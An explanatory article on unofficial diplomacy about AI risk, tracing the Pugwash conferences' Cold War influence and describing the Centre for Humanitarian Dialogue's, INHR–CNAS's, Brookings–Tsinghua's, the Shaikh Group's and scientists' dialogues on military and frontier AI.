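# The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and other unofficial diplomatic channels on AI risk

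## How unofficial diplomacy works and what the Pugwash conferences achieved

Unofficial diplomacy is discussion between people from rival countries who have no power to commit their governments. Scientists, scholars, retired officials and sometimes serving diplomats meet in private and look for ideas that their governments might later take up. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private mediation foundation in Geneva, brings experts and officials together this way to discuss the dangers of military artificial intelligence (AI), and several other groups hold similar talks. Their best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957.

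Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks among experts and former officials who cannot bind their governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part in unofficial talks, usually in a personal capacity. Their presence gives participants a more direct way to reach ministers, but may also make everyone more guarded. "Private diplomacy" covers any mediation or dialogue that a non-governmental body convenes, whichever track its participants belong to.

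The term "Track II" dates from 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville and the psychiatrist William Davidson published "Foreign Policy According to Freud" in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They defined it loosely as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that appeals to goodwill and reason. Montville's 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* also quotes a stricter definition he wrote in 1987. In it, he described Track II as a way to help official leaders by exploring solutions out of public view, and insisted that it was no substitute for talks between governments.

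### From a meeting to a policy

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study that weighs Track II diplomacy as a use of philanthropic money, Rani distinguishes two theories of how such talks might lower the risk of war. The first is that participants invent policies that officials could not safely propose, and the second is that they build trust and pass on information, so that each side understands the other better. The first theory depends on six successive steps, any of which can fail.

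1. A convenor invites people from both sides. Both governments have to tolerate the host, since either can keep its citizens at home. If one of them decides that the host serves the other, the channel closes.
2. The participants understand their own government's worries and can reach the people who decide. Those with the best access are often the most careful to repeat the official line, while the freest talkers may have nobody at home to tell.
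3. They talk without attribution, so anyone can float an idea and disown it later. The same cover lets a participant plant a message, and listeners have to guess which remarks are candid.
4. Some of them write an idea down. A text travels better than the memory of a conversation, but bargaining over its wording can leave only what nobody minds.
5. They brief officials at home. There the idea competes with advice from ministries and intelligence services, which may regard the participants as amateurs.
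6. Governments adopt the idea, change it or drop it. Even when they adopt it, they might have done so anyway.

Unofficial talks occasionally become official negotiations. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of contacts that a Norwegian scholar had started unofficially. But Montville used Oslo to illustrate a weakness of the trust theory. Negotiators who had met for years became close, and their closeness did not spread to their leaders or publics.

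### How Pugwash began and ran its meetings

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. Its signatories, who included Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the expense of the businessman Cyrus Eaton. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the organisation that followed as openly elitist. A small Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on personal recommendation, and attending one year did not guarantee an invitation the next. Participants hoped to pass what they learned to governments discreetly, through political contacts.

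Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who served as secretary general, said participants came "representing nobody but ourselves". The leaders knew this was partly a fiction. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set national loyalty aside a myth, but one the project needed. Western critics did not believe it. In 1961 the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed a list of charges, including that the conferences weakened American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression and that the organisers hid the proceedings from the public. To reduce such criticism, senior American and British members recruited Western scientists from the political left and right, including some with ties to government.

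Donald Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, wrote the best inside account of the meetings. *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) records his private conversations at two conferences in England in 1962. Over lunch, a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, mentioned a friend who commanded a division and might fire his nuclear weapons without permission if facing destruction. Brennan suggested fitting the weapons with combination locks and leaving the combinations with a higher headquarters. Talensky and two other Soviet participants showed no real interest. The physicist Lev Artsimovitch studied a sketch of the scheme for about half a minute, objected that the headquarters would become a tempting target, and took the sketch with him when he left.

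Brennan was sure the idea would reach Moscow but could not tell whether anyone there would use it. He was just as unsure how to interpret Soviet remarks. When General Talensky said that the Soviet Union now had plenty of mobile weapons, which are hard to destroy in a first strike, Brennan thought he might have meant the message for American officials. Written work was even harder. A plan for a joint arms control journal collapsed that September because its Soviet editors could not promise a Russian edition that would circulate freely.

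The size of a meeting also affected how useful it was. About fifty people attended the first meeting, in Cambridge, and roughly two hundred attended the second, in London. Everyone who went to both found the Cambridge meeting much more useful, according to the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*. However, the idea that spread furthest came from the London meeting.

### The sealed seismic stations

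The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. By 1962 they agreed that each could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own instruments. Underground tests were the obstacle, because a buried explosion can look like an earthquake in seismometer readings. American officials therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet officials called such visits spying.

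At the London conference, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a way around this. Unmanned stations, soon known as "black boxes", would record tremors inside each country with sealed equipment. An international authority would periodically collect the boxes and analyse the records. The signatories wrote that, with enough stations, the authority would need "very few on-site inspections", as quoted in FAS's *Newsletter* (1962).

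The proposal reached Khrushchev within weeks. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a private letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) asked whether the president had noticed the suggestion, which he credited to two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. He offered to accept two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power. He was encouraged that prominent Americans at Pugwash had approved, and concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement."

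John F. Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, two former ambassadors to Moscow. In the recording, transcribed by Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Thompson saw some value in stations that reported constantly by radio, since a station that fell silent would raise the alarm. But Bohlen understood that no reading could distinguish certain natural events from a nuclear explosion, so someone would still have to inspect the site.

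That became the American position. In October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* called the Pugwash suggestions interesting and worth developing, but asked for a modest number of inspections and far more than two or three stations. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had similar advice. He told the House of Commons in November that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but that a very large number of boxes would be necessary and somebody might tamper with them, according to The Press's *A-Test Ban* (1962).

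In December, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev named three sites for seismic stations and accepted two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that all three sites were unsuitable because they lay outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there would help detect tremors, but showing that a tremor was a natural earthquake required instruments inside those zones, around Kamchatka and Tashkent. He also corrected Khrushchev's belief that the United States had agreed to the scheme, explaining that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves, that none had consulted responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist.

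Khrushchev and Kennedy disagreed about whose idea it was. Khrushchev called it a British proposal. Kennedy had praised Bullard and Penney in October, but in December he wrote that his staff had told him the proposal was Soviet. The scientists had been able to sign it because they were acting unofficially, but their unofficial status also misled Khrushchev into thinking the Americans had consented and made it easy for Kennedy to disown the proposal.

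Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of the stations. The remaining dispute was over the number of inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators had asked for eight to ten and came down to seven, but the Soviet side would not go above three, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Towards a Test Ban*. In New York, the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov denied that there was a scientific basis for any particular number, according to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He read out Khrushchev's limit of two or three stations and two or three inspections, by invitation only. The Soviet Union had already offered three inspections in August 1960 and withdrawn the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

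The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It leaves out underground tests because seismologists could not yet identify every tremor and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The black-box proposal passed through the first five steps about as fast as an unofficial idea can, but failed at the sixth. The treaty did not need the boxes, because Khrushchev and Kennedy had both accepted national instruments for the three environments it covers before Pugwash met in London.

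### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The case for a larger success rests on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. Many American arms controllers had come to think that such defences made both sides less safe. If one country builds them, its rival may fear losing the ability to retaliate after an attack, and so build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. This conclusion seems odd at first because it means a government should leave its own cities exposed.

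American scientists made this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller US–Soviet study group. Brennan recorded an early planning session for such a group, held in Cambridge in 1962. The American side included the chemist Paul Doty and Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

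The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these exchanges changed the minds of Soviet scientists, who then influenced their government. Rani examined each step of this account and found the last one the weakest. There was some evidence that the scientists influenced Soviet leaders, but it seemed about as likely that the leaders would have accepted limits whatever they thought of the theory. In response to a reader's criticism, Rani said that Pugwash had probably been necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, though not for the treaty itself. When the same reader warned against choosing a case because it had succeeded, Rani replied that a few big successes may account for most of the value of Track II. That is a reasonable argument for studying Pugwash, but it gives little reason to expect the next dialogue to match it.

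A rival explanation gives the scientists a much smaller role. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty's success to the way its supporters served the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side all at once. On that reading, an official could back the treaty without accepting that missile defence was dangerous.

### What historians credit and what they dispute

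Few historians doubt that Pugwash carried ideas between the blocs. Kraft and Sachse survey scholars' assessments. Emmanuel Adler called it a "switchboard", Bernd Kubbig called its scientists "icebreakers", and Kai-Henrik Barth credited it with new ideas that shaped policy on the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) made the fullest case that such networks mattered, against observers who thought their influence negligible. Harsher critics have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

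Later archival work has been more cautious. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) distinguish direct influence on a policy from influence on the climate in which officials make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant papers remain classified, and discreet channels leave few traces.

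The record offers strong evidence that Pugwash transmitted ideas, but much weaker evidence that it influenced decisions. For example, Pugwash (1964) published a newsletter expressing "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let both superpowers keep a small number of missiles during disarmament. Within days of the proposal, the physicist Bernard Feld, who had been at the Cambridge meeting, noted its resemblance to Western ideas in a letter that FAS reprinted. But he did not mention Pugwash, and those ideas were circulating widely.

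Several conditions helped Pugwash, and talks on AI may lack some of them. Rani stresses access to decision-makers, trust built over repeated meetings, and a political moment when leaders already had reasons to agree. Participants also had standing at home. Vasily Emelyanov had run the Soviet atomic energy committee until 1961, and Penney had led the work on Britain's bomb. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to discuss nuclear policy. States owned the weapons, so a few governments could stop testing by order. A nuclear explosion is also a physical event that instruments can at least partly detect from outside.

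Pugwash has taken up AI, mostly where it touches nuclear weapons. Its *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes a July 2025 meeting in Chicago, where off-the-record panels discussed AI in nuclear command and calls for stronger human control. On 13 July 2026, Pugwash gathered 20 specialists in Rome to discuss AI in early warning, in command and control, and in the verification of arms agreements. Its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) presents their views, but not as a consensus. Pugwash then helped to organise an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican, whose participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations, as Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). They announced the declaration at Rome's city hall, returning to the public approach of the 1955 manifesto.

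## The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's talks on military AI

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) mainly mediates in armed conflicts. Its staff carry messages between governments and rebels, negotiate safe access for vaccination teams and advise on ceasefires. The foundation dates from 1999 and has worked in China since 2008. According to its annual report for 2025, *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace*, it had an income of 46.1 million Swiss francs that year, 348 staff and 64 projects in more than 40 countries.

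Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland gave HD core support, which it can spend as it chooses. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Australia and private donors also gave substantial sums. HD names neither the United States nor China as a donor, which probably helps when it hosts people from both. But all the governments it names are Western, which might make a Chinese participant wary.

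AI is a small part of HD's work. Its Digital Conflict programme, which covers social media, cyberattacks and outer space as well as AI, accounts for 8 per cent of operational spending, and its China programme for 4 per cent. If operational spending roughly equalled income, the digital programme would have spent about 3.7 million francs on all four subjects.

HD also depends on the tolerance of governments that have no obligation to it. Russian authorities arrested one of its staff, Laurent Vinatier, in Moscow in the summer of 2024 and held him until early 2026.

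### The draft code of conduct

HD spent two years consulting Chinese and American experts and a delegation from Europe and Latin America, in person and online, on a code of conduct for military systems that use AI. The participants were academics and former officials with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law.

Some participants in the talks had already attended United Nations meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Delegates at those meetings speak for their governments, and anything they concede is on the record. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue wanted to find out whether experts could agree on limits if they set those public positions aside. It concentrated on the countries with the most advanced technology and wanted to act before such weapons became too common to restrict. The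 timing makes sense because a military gives up less by renouncing a weapon it does not yet rely on.

According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, a short notice about the draft, the experts agreed that considering such restrictions could make the systems safer and make accidental use or escalation less likely. This falls short of agreeing that their governments should adopt the restrictions. HD's descriptions of the draft give no date and do not list the restrictions.

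### The China–Europe dialogues and the misidentified ship

On 24 October 2023, Adam Cooper and Netta Goussac of HD proposed a dialogue on the military risks of AI to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese participants included Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law (CISS 2023). CISS also runs a US–China dialogue with the Brookings Institution. It is a useful partner for HD because it does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, and so has a way to reach officials.

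HD and CISS then held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The participants came from think tanks, universities, technology companies and international organisations. They first sorted the risks into types, then worked through two scenarios, and finally discussed confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the chance of one side misreading the other. The hosts' joint account, CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), is dated April, and CISS posted it on 18 June.

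In the first scenario, an AI decision-support system at sea misidentifies a civilian vessel. Such software analyses data and recommends actions to a commander, who still decides. The participants worried about gaps and biases in the training data, automated decisions, and the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to communicate after an incident.

These problems could combine. Suppose a navy patrols a disputed strait with software trained to classify ships mainly on traffic from other waters. A fishing boat approaches on an irregular course with its transponder off. The training data included few boats like it, and the software labels it as probably hostile. The commander has a few minutes to decide and a confident recommendation on the screen. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own doubts, a habit known as automation bias, so the commander opens fire.

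The boat's home country now sees a warship killing its fishermen. Its coastguard, navy and foreign ministry may each hear a different version of events. The first navy may soon realise that its software was wrong, but it has no agreed channel for reporting the error or agreed form of evidence to offer. If the home country sends its own warships, the same software will classify those too.

The experts proposed dealing with such cases in stages. Governments would first work on technical faults, such as bias and unreliability, and explain to each other how their approaches differ. They would also exchange information and communicate quickly about incidents, including technical vulnerabilities. The experts wanted militaries to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical points so that people have time to judge. In the example, better training data might have prevented the wrong label, a pause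 might have saved the fishermen, and an agreed channel might have kept the second country's warships in port.

Two of these proposals conflict with the reasons militaries want the software. Armed forces buy decision-support systems partly for their speed, and a navy that builds in a pause has to worry that its opponent will not. Disclosing a vulnerability is also awkward, because a rival who learns how a classifier fails also learns how to fool it. The experts acknowledged the conflict between speed and safety. However, their published proposals do not specify who would notify whom, how soon, or how much they would have to disclose, and a navy would need those details before it could use the measures.

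The second scenario concerned who is accountable when an AI-enabled weapon does something unintended in a land conflict. The participants separated technical design standards from policies on use. A design standard might prevent a repeat if a weapon hit the wrong target because of poor training data, but if a commander had sent it somewhere nobody had tested it, the remedy would be a rule about where forces may use it.

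The experts also pointed out that private companies now develop much of the technology, which weakens states' direct control over it. They recommended holding the dialogue regularly and inviting representatives of defence and foreign policy institutions as observers. Their presence would move the dialogue, which both hosts call Track II, towards Track 1.5.

### Talks with serving officials

HD had already brought officials into other parts of its AI work. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea organised five regional consultations to prepare for an intergovernmental summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. HD ran a one-day forecasting exercise before four of them, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago. The fifth, for Europe and North America, took place online, and HD ran no exercise before it.

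Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, attended all five consultations. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) describes exercises that presented participants with specific situations. One involved a country buying an AI surveillance system from abroad, another involved military decisions under high tension and time pressure, and a third involved police software trained on public databases and synthetic data. The next day's consultation was an official meeting, so HD was helping governments prepare for their own talks. By HD's own count, the exercises reached officials from more than 50 countries (Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, *HD's impact in 2024*, 2025).

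The same year, HD convened officials from what it called geopolitically diverse states to discuss the risks of military AI. A second meeting, the Structured Dialogue on military AI and international security, followed in Geneva in September 2025. Military and foreign ministry officials from 12 states focused on how decision-support systems might escalate a conflict. HD then raised some of the same issues in its China–Europe talks.

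The Structured Dialogue counts as Track 1.5 because it includes serving officials. HD has not named the 12 states, so it is unclear whether the United States or China took part. It mentions the Gulf, Asia, Europe and Latin America, but not North America.

In 2025 HD also held what it describes as the first bilateral expert dialogue between South Korea and Japan on governing military AI. Defence, legal and technology specialists discussed escalation risks and confidence-building measures. Because both countries are American allies, they should find it easier to agree than rivals would, though an agreement between them would reduce danger less.

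HD's public record on military AI is thinnest for the United States and China. In 2024 it brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss nuclear risks and maritime security, with a focus on unintended escalation involving unmanned naval vessels. This subject is close to AI, but HD did not present the talks as a dialogue on AI. Its US–China work in 2025 dealt with collisions at sea, military rivalry, trade in critical minerals and nuclear risks. HD lists no US–China talks on AI in its report for that year, but it leaves out work that has to stay confidential, so such talks may have taken place.

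### The INHR–CNAS dialogue on testing military AI

Another dialogue on military AI with American and Chinese participants has published much more detail. Its hosts are INHR, an American-registered non-profit with a branch in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and people from industry take part, and they come from 13 countries, including Russia and India. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate money, has funded the dialogue.

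Around 2020, American and Chinese participants in this series of talks were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). This work overlaps in subject with HD's draft code. HD does not mention INHR or CNAS in its descriptions of the code, and CNAS does not mention HD in its account of the dialogue's later white paper.

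DefenseScoop interviewed two American participants before the group met in Thailand in May 2024. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who spoke anonymously. The article did not name the hosts, but CNAS (2024) lists the article among its press coverage, and INHR says a working group of its dialogue met in Thailand that month.

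The former official described a role-play the group had used to show why general principles were not enough. It involved invented countries with names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. An algorithm goes wrong, and one country's weapon unintentionally hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot. The players soon saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe the attack was unintended. A government could make the claim credible only if it had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. The official thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese side to discuss technical details, although that is an American's impression of what the Chinese participants concluded.

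Other sessions went less smoothly. Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, and the official asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The participant who told the story was not sure whether the official was joking. Brennan had the same trouble interpreting Soviet remarks at Pugwash in 1962.

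The American participants briefed Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. They assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on them. The former official did not mind, because an intelligence report might get the group's ideas to the Chinese government faster.

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper recommending 22 practices for test and evaluation, which checks whether a military system works as intended before and during its use. They had discussed and revised the paper for nearly two years, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The practices fall into three groups and are worded more fully in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

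- Ten concern design and development. Testers should use data gathered in conditions close to those of real operations, and repeat the tests before every move to a different environment. They should also check whether human operators can actually supervise the system in those conditions.
- Five concern deployment. Militaries should look for possible catastrophic errors, above all in strategic command and control, and use "red teams" to attack a system's design before the enemy does. They should take special care with systems that continue to learn in the field, since these can drift into states that nobody has tested.
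- Seven concern standards, incidents and confidence-building. States should publish parts of their testing procedures and consider which practices could become binding. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle and pause when the effects of a system are unknown.

The practice on incidents addresses the problem from the role-play. Governments would consider setting standards for investigating serious accidents with military AI. The standards could cover how severe an accident must be to require an investigation, whether foreigners may take part, how to protect classified information, how to fix the fault and how much to disclose. A country with published test criteria and an agreed investigation procedure could show them to a rival after an accident. The China–Europe group wanted prompt communication about incidents, and this practice gives more detail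 on what governments might communicate.

Even so, the white paper leaves the hardest choices to governments. The former official doubted that either China or the United States would let the other lead an investigation into its military. The paper also sets no acceptable error rate. It recommends that militaries using generative AI in weapons and critical decision-support systems keep errors within "negligible limits" and specify those limits themselves. The exchange about 75 per cent helps explain why the experts did not try to agree on a figure.

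The dialogue has since taken up AI and biology. A working group that began meeting in May 2024 produced INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which lists 20 measures against the use of AI to design or make biological weapons. It advises governments to have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, to test powerful models for dangerous biological abilities, to consider whether developers should restrict access to some models trained on sensitive biological data, and to name an official contact point for such risks.

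Fourteen organisations endorsed the December 2025 text, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and St Petersburg State University. Working group members took part as individuals, and INHR cautions that the list does not necessarily represent all their views. CNAS staff helped draft the text, but CNAS did not sign because it makes no institutional endorsements.

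## How the Brookings–Tsinghua, Shaikh Group and scientists' dialogues differ from HD's

CISS's dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, covers mostly the same topics as its talks with HD, but with Americans instead of Europeans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the dialogue began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026. HD has not described an AI dialogue of its own that has lasted as long.

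Two other channels focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged meetings between Western AI companies and Chinese experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists, who publish what they agree on.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In the Brookings Institution's 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, participants described how the dialogue started. Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the first round took place three months later. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, recalled that people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race while the two countries barely communicated on the subject.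 He thought rules on nuclear weapons had begun with the two superpowers and spread from there, and he hoped rules on AI would do the same. HD has involved more countries, with 12 states in its Structured Dialogue.

The Berggruen Institute and Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has led the American side in recent years. The Chinese team includes two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", according to an interim report on the dialogue by Tsinghua CISS (2024).

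Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood the technology. Meserole found the memos on how AI fails most useful. If American officials believe that Chinese engineers do not understand these failures, they may expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. Chinese officials may reason the same way about the United States. A competent memo from the other side weakens this reasoning, although it shows only what a few experts know and not what their army does.

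The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, began with short hypothetical cases, some involving nuclear weapons. The Americans wrote some and the Chinese wrote others, so she could see which dangers worried each side most. When the two sides later met in person, they played in mixed teams. Schneider never named the countries in her scenarios, and she wrote each accident so that either side could have caused it. This made it easier for the players to look for a way out together without defending their own governments.

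Players in a game like this know that they are dealing with an accident and can concentrate on containing it, but a government in a real crisis would first have to decide whether to believe that it was one. The INHR role-play with Green-Land and Blue-Land was about that doubt.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries. The teams had found that they used the same words for different things, and at the seventh round they set up a working group on terms. Tsinghua CISS reported that by February 2023 it had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that the two had jointly interpreted 25. "Jointly interpreted" seems to mean that each side had explained the term to the other, because the glossaries they published in 2024 give separate definitions.

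The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept their definitions separate on purpose. Brookings explained that they did not want the "lowest common denominator" and preferred to compare what their governments' agencies had published. A single text would have required negotiating wording that neither team had the authority to impose on its armed forces. It could also have hidden the disagreements they were trying to find. In Brookings's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts call the two lists "parallel" and caution that no definition is official.

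In their entry for "meaningful human control", the American experts list three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the action is lawful. The weapon's designers must also have built and tested it, and the military must have trained its operators, so that control is effective in practice.

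In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that the phrase was coined by scholars and is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that a person confirms the system's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

Each definition may allow a strike that the other rules out, so two governments could both promise meaningful human control and permit different weapons. If an officer pressed "confirm" on a strike against the misidentified fishing boat in HD's scenario because the software had labelled it hostile, that would appear to satisfy the Chinese definition, since a person confirmed the strike. It probably would not satisfy the American one, because the officer knew too little and nobody had tested the software in those waters. If a well-informed commander launched a thoroughly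 tested weapon that picked its own target an hour later, that might satisfy the American definition, but it would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirmed the strike.

The gap is wider for autonomous weapons. The American experts follow the Pentagon in defining them as any weapons that can choose and attack their own targets. The Chinese experts cite their government's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable systems. An unacceptable system is lethal, acts without human control for its entire mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways humans cannot predict. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban on unacceptable systems would restrict them little. An American reader who took "autonomous weapons" in the Pentagon's sense would think China had offered far more than it had.

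The teams have kept adding terms. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms on AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions include "loss of control", which the experts define as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system.

### What the teams agree on and where they stop

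The two teams agree that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human oversight. They also agree that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

More recently, members have published detailed proposals under their own names. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: a failure or decision that starts it, the action that other states observe, the damage, and the response. She suggests that governments could decide which crises to address first by ranking them by probability and seriousness, by the number of ways each could happen, or by how soon the technology will be ready. Sun Chenghao of CISS replied that nobody has enough data on military AI failures to calculate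 probabilities. He preferred to start with the most mature systems while watching for new ones that might develop suddenly.

Sun, a Chinese member, also objected that in many supposedly supervised systems, humans only give formal approval and have little real chance to intervene, as with the officer who presses "confirm".

Kahl's contribution more closely resembles the measures that HD's China–Europe group proposed. He suggested that the two militaries notify each other of exercises involving AI, exchange their testing principles without sharing code, and agree how to communicate when a system does something unintended. But he also explained why such agreements are hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that uses AI may look the same as one that does not, and the same software may run on civilian and military networks. A military that disclosed enough to reassure its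 rival might also show the rival where to attack.

The members are limited in what they can tell each other. When a journalist asked at the webinar how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, the panel was silent at first. Schneider then said nobody there could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies while the group was still waiting for similar ones from China. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said new sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold. She believed it had met its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but admitted that political tension had limited its progress.

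### The Shaikh Group's meetings with AI companies

The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates in conflict regions such as the Middle East, invited people who build AI models, whereas HD and Brookings mostly invite people who know how governments think. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that the group had held two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which retold the story, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere attended, along with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. A participant said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

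The participants discussed the dangers of AI and investment in safety research. They also discussed proposals related to the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and Britain's AI safety summit that November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The big Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, DailyAI reported.

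This made the meetings lopsided. An OpenAI or Anthropic researcher could argue internally for a different safety test for the company's next model, while a Tsinghua professor might persuade an official or advise a company but could not change how Tencent trained its models. One participant thought international safety standards were impossible without agreement among the people in the room, yet several companies that would have to follow those standards were absent.

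Company staff also know things that their employers and governments would not want them to share. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that participants in unofficial talks about advanced AI might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems, or reveal how capable their own systems are. Safety and capability are not always easy to separate. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control, but also more useful to its owner. Guest and Williams suggest safer subjects, including lessons from outside audits, ways to regulate developers, and limits that no AI system should cross. These subjects leave plenty to discuss, but exclude some of the technical detail that would make safety advice most useful.

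Almost everything publicly known about the Geneva meetings comes from one newspaper report that relied partly on unnamed participants. The Shaikh Group does not appear to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a joint text. There also seems to be no public account of a later meeting, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the talks ended or continued in secret.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

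The scientists' dialogues took the opposite approach to publicity. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started them, and Geoffrey Hinton joined later. Bengio, Yao and Hinton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

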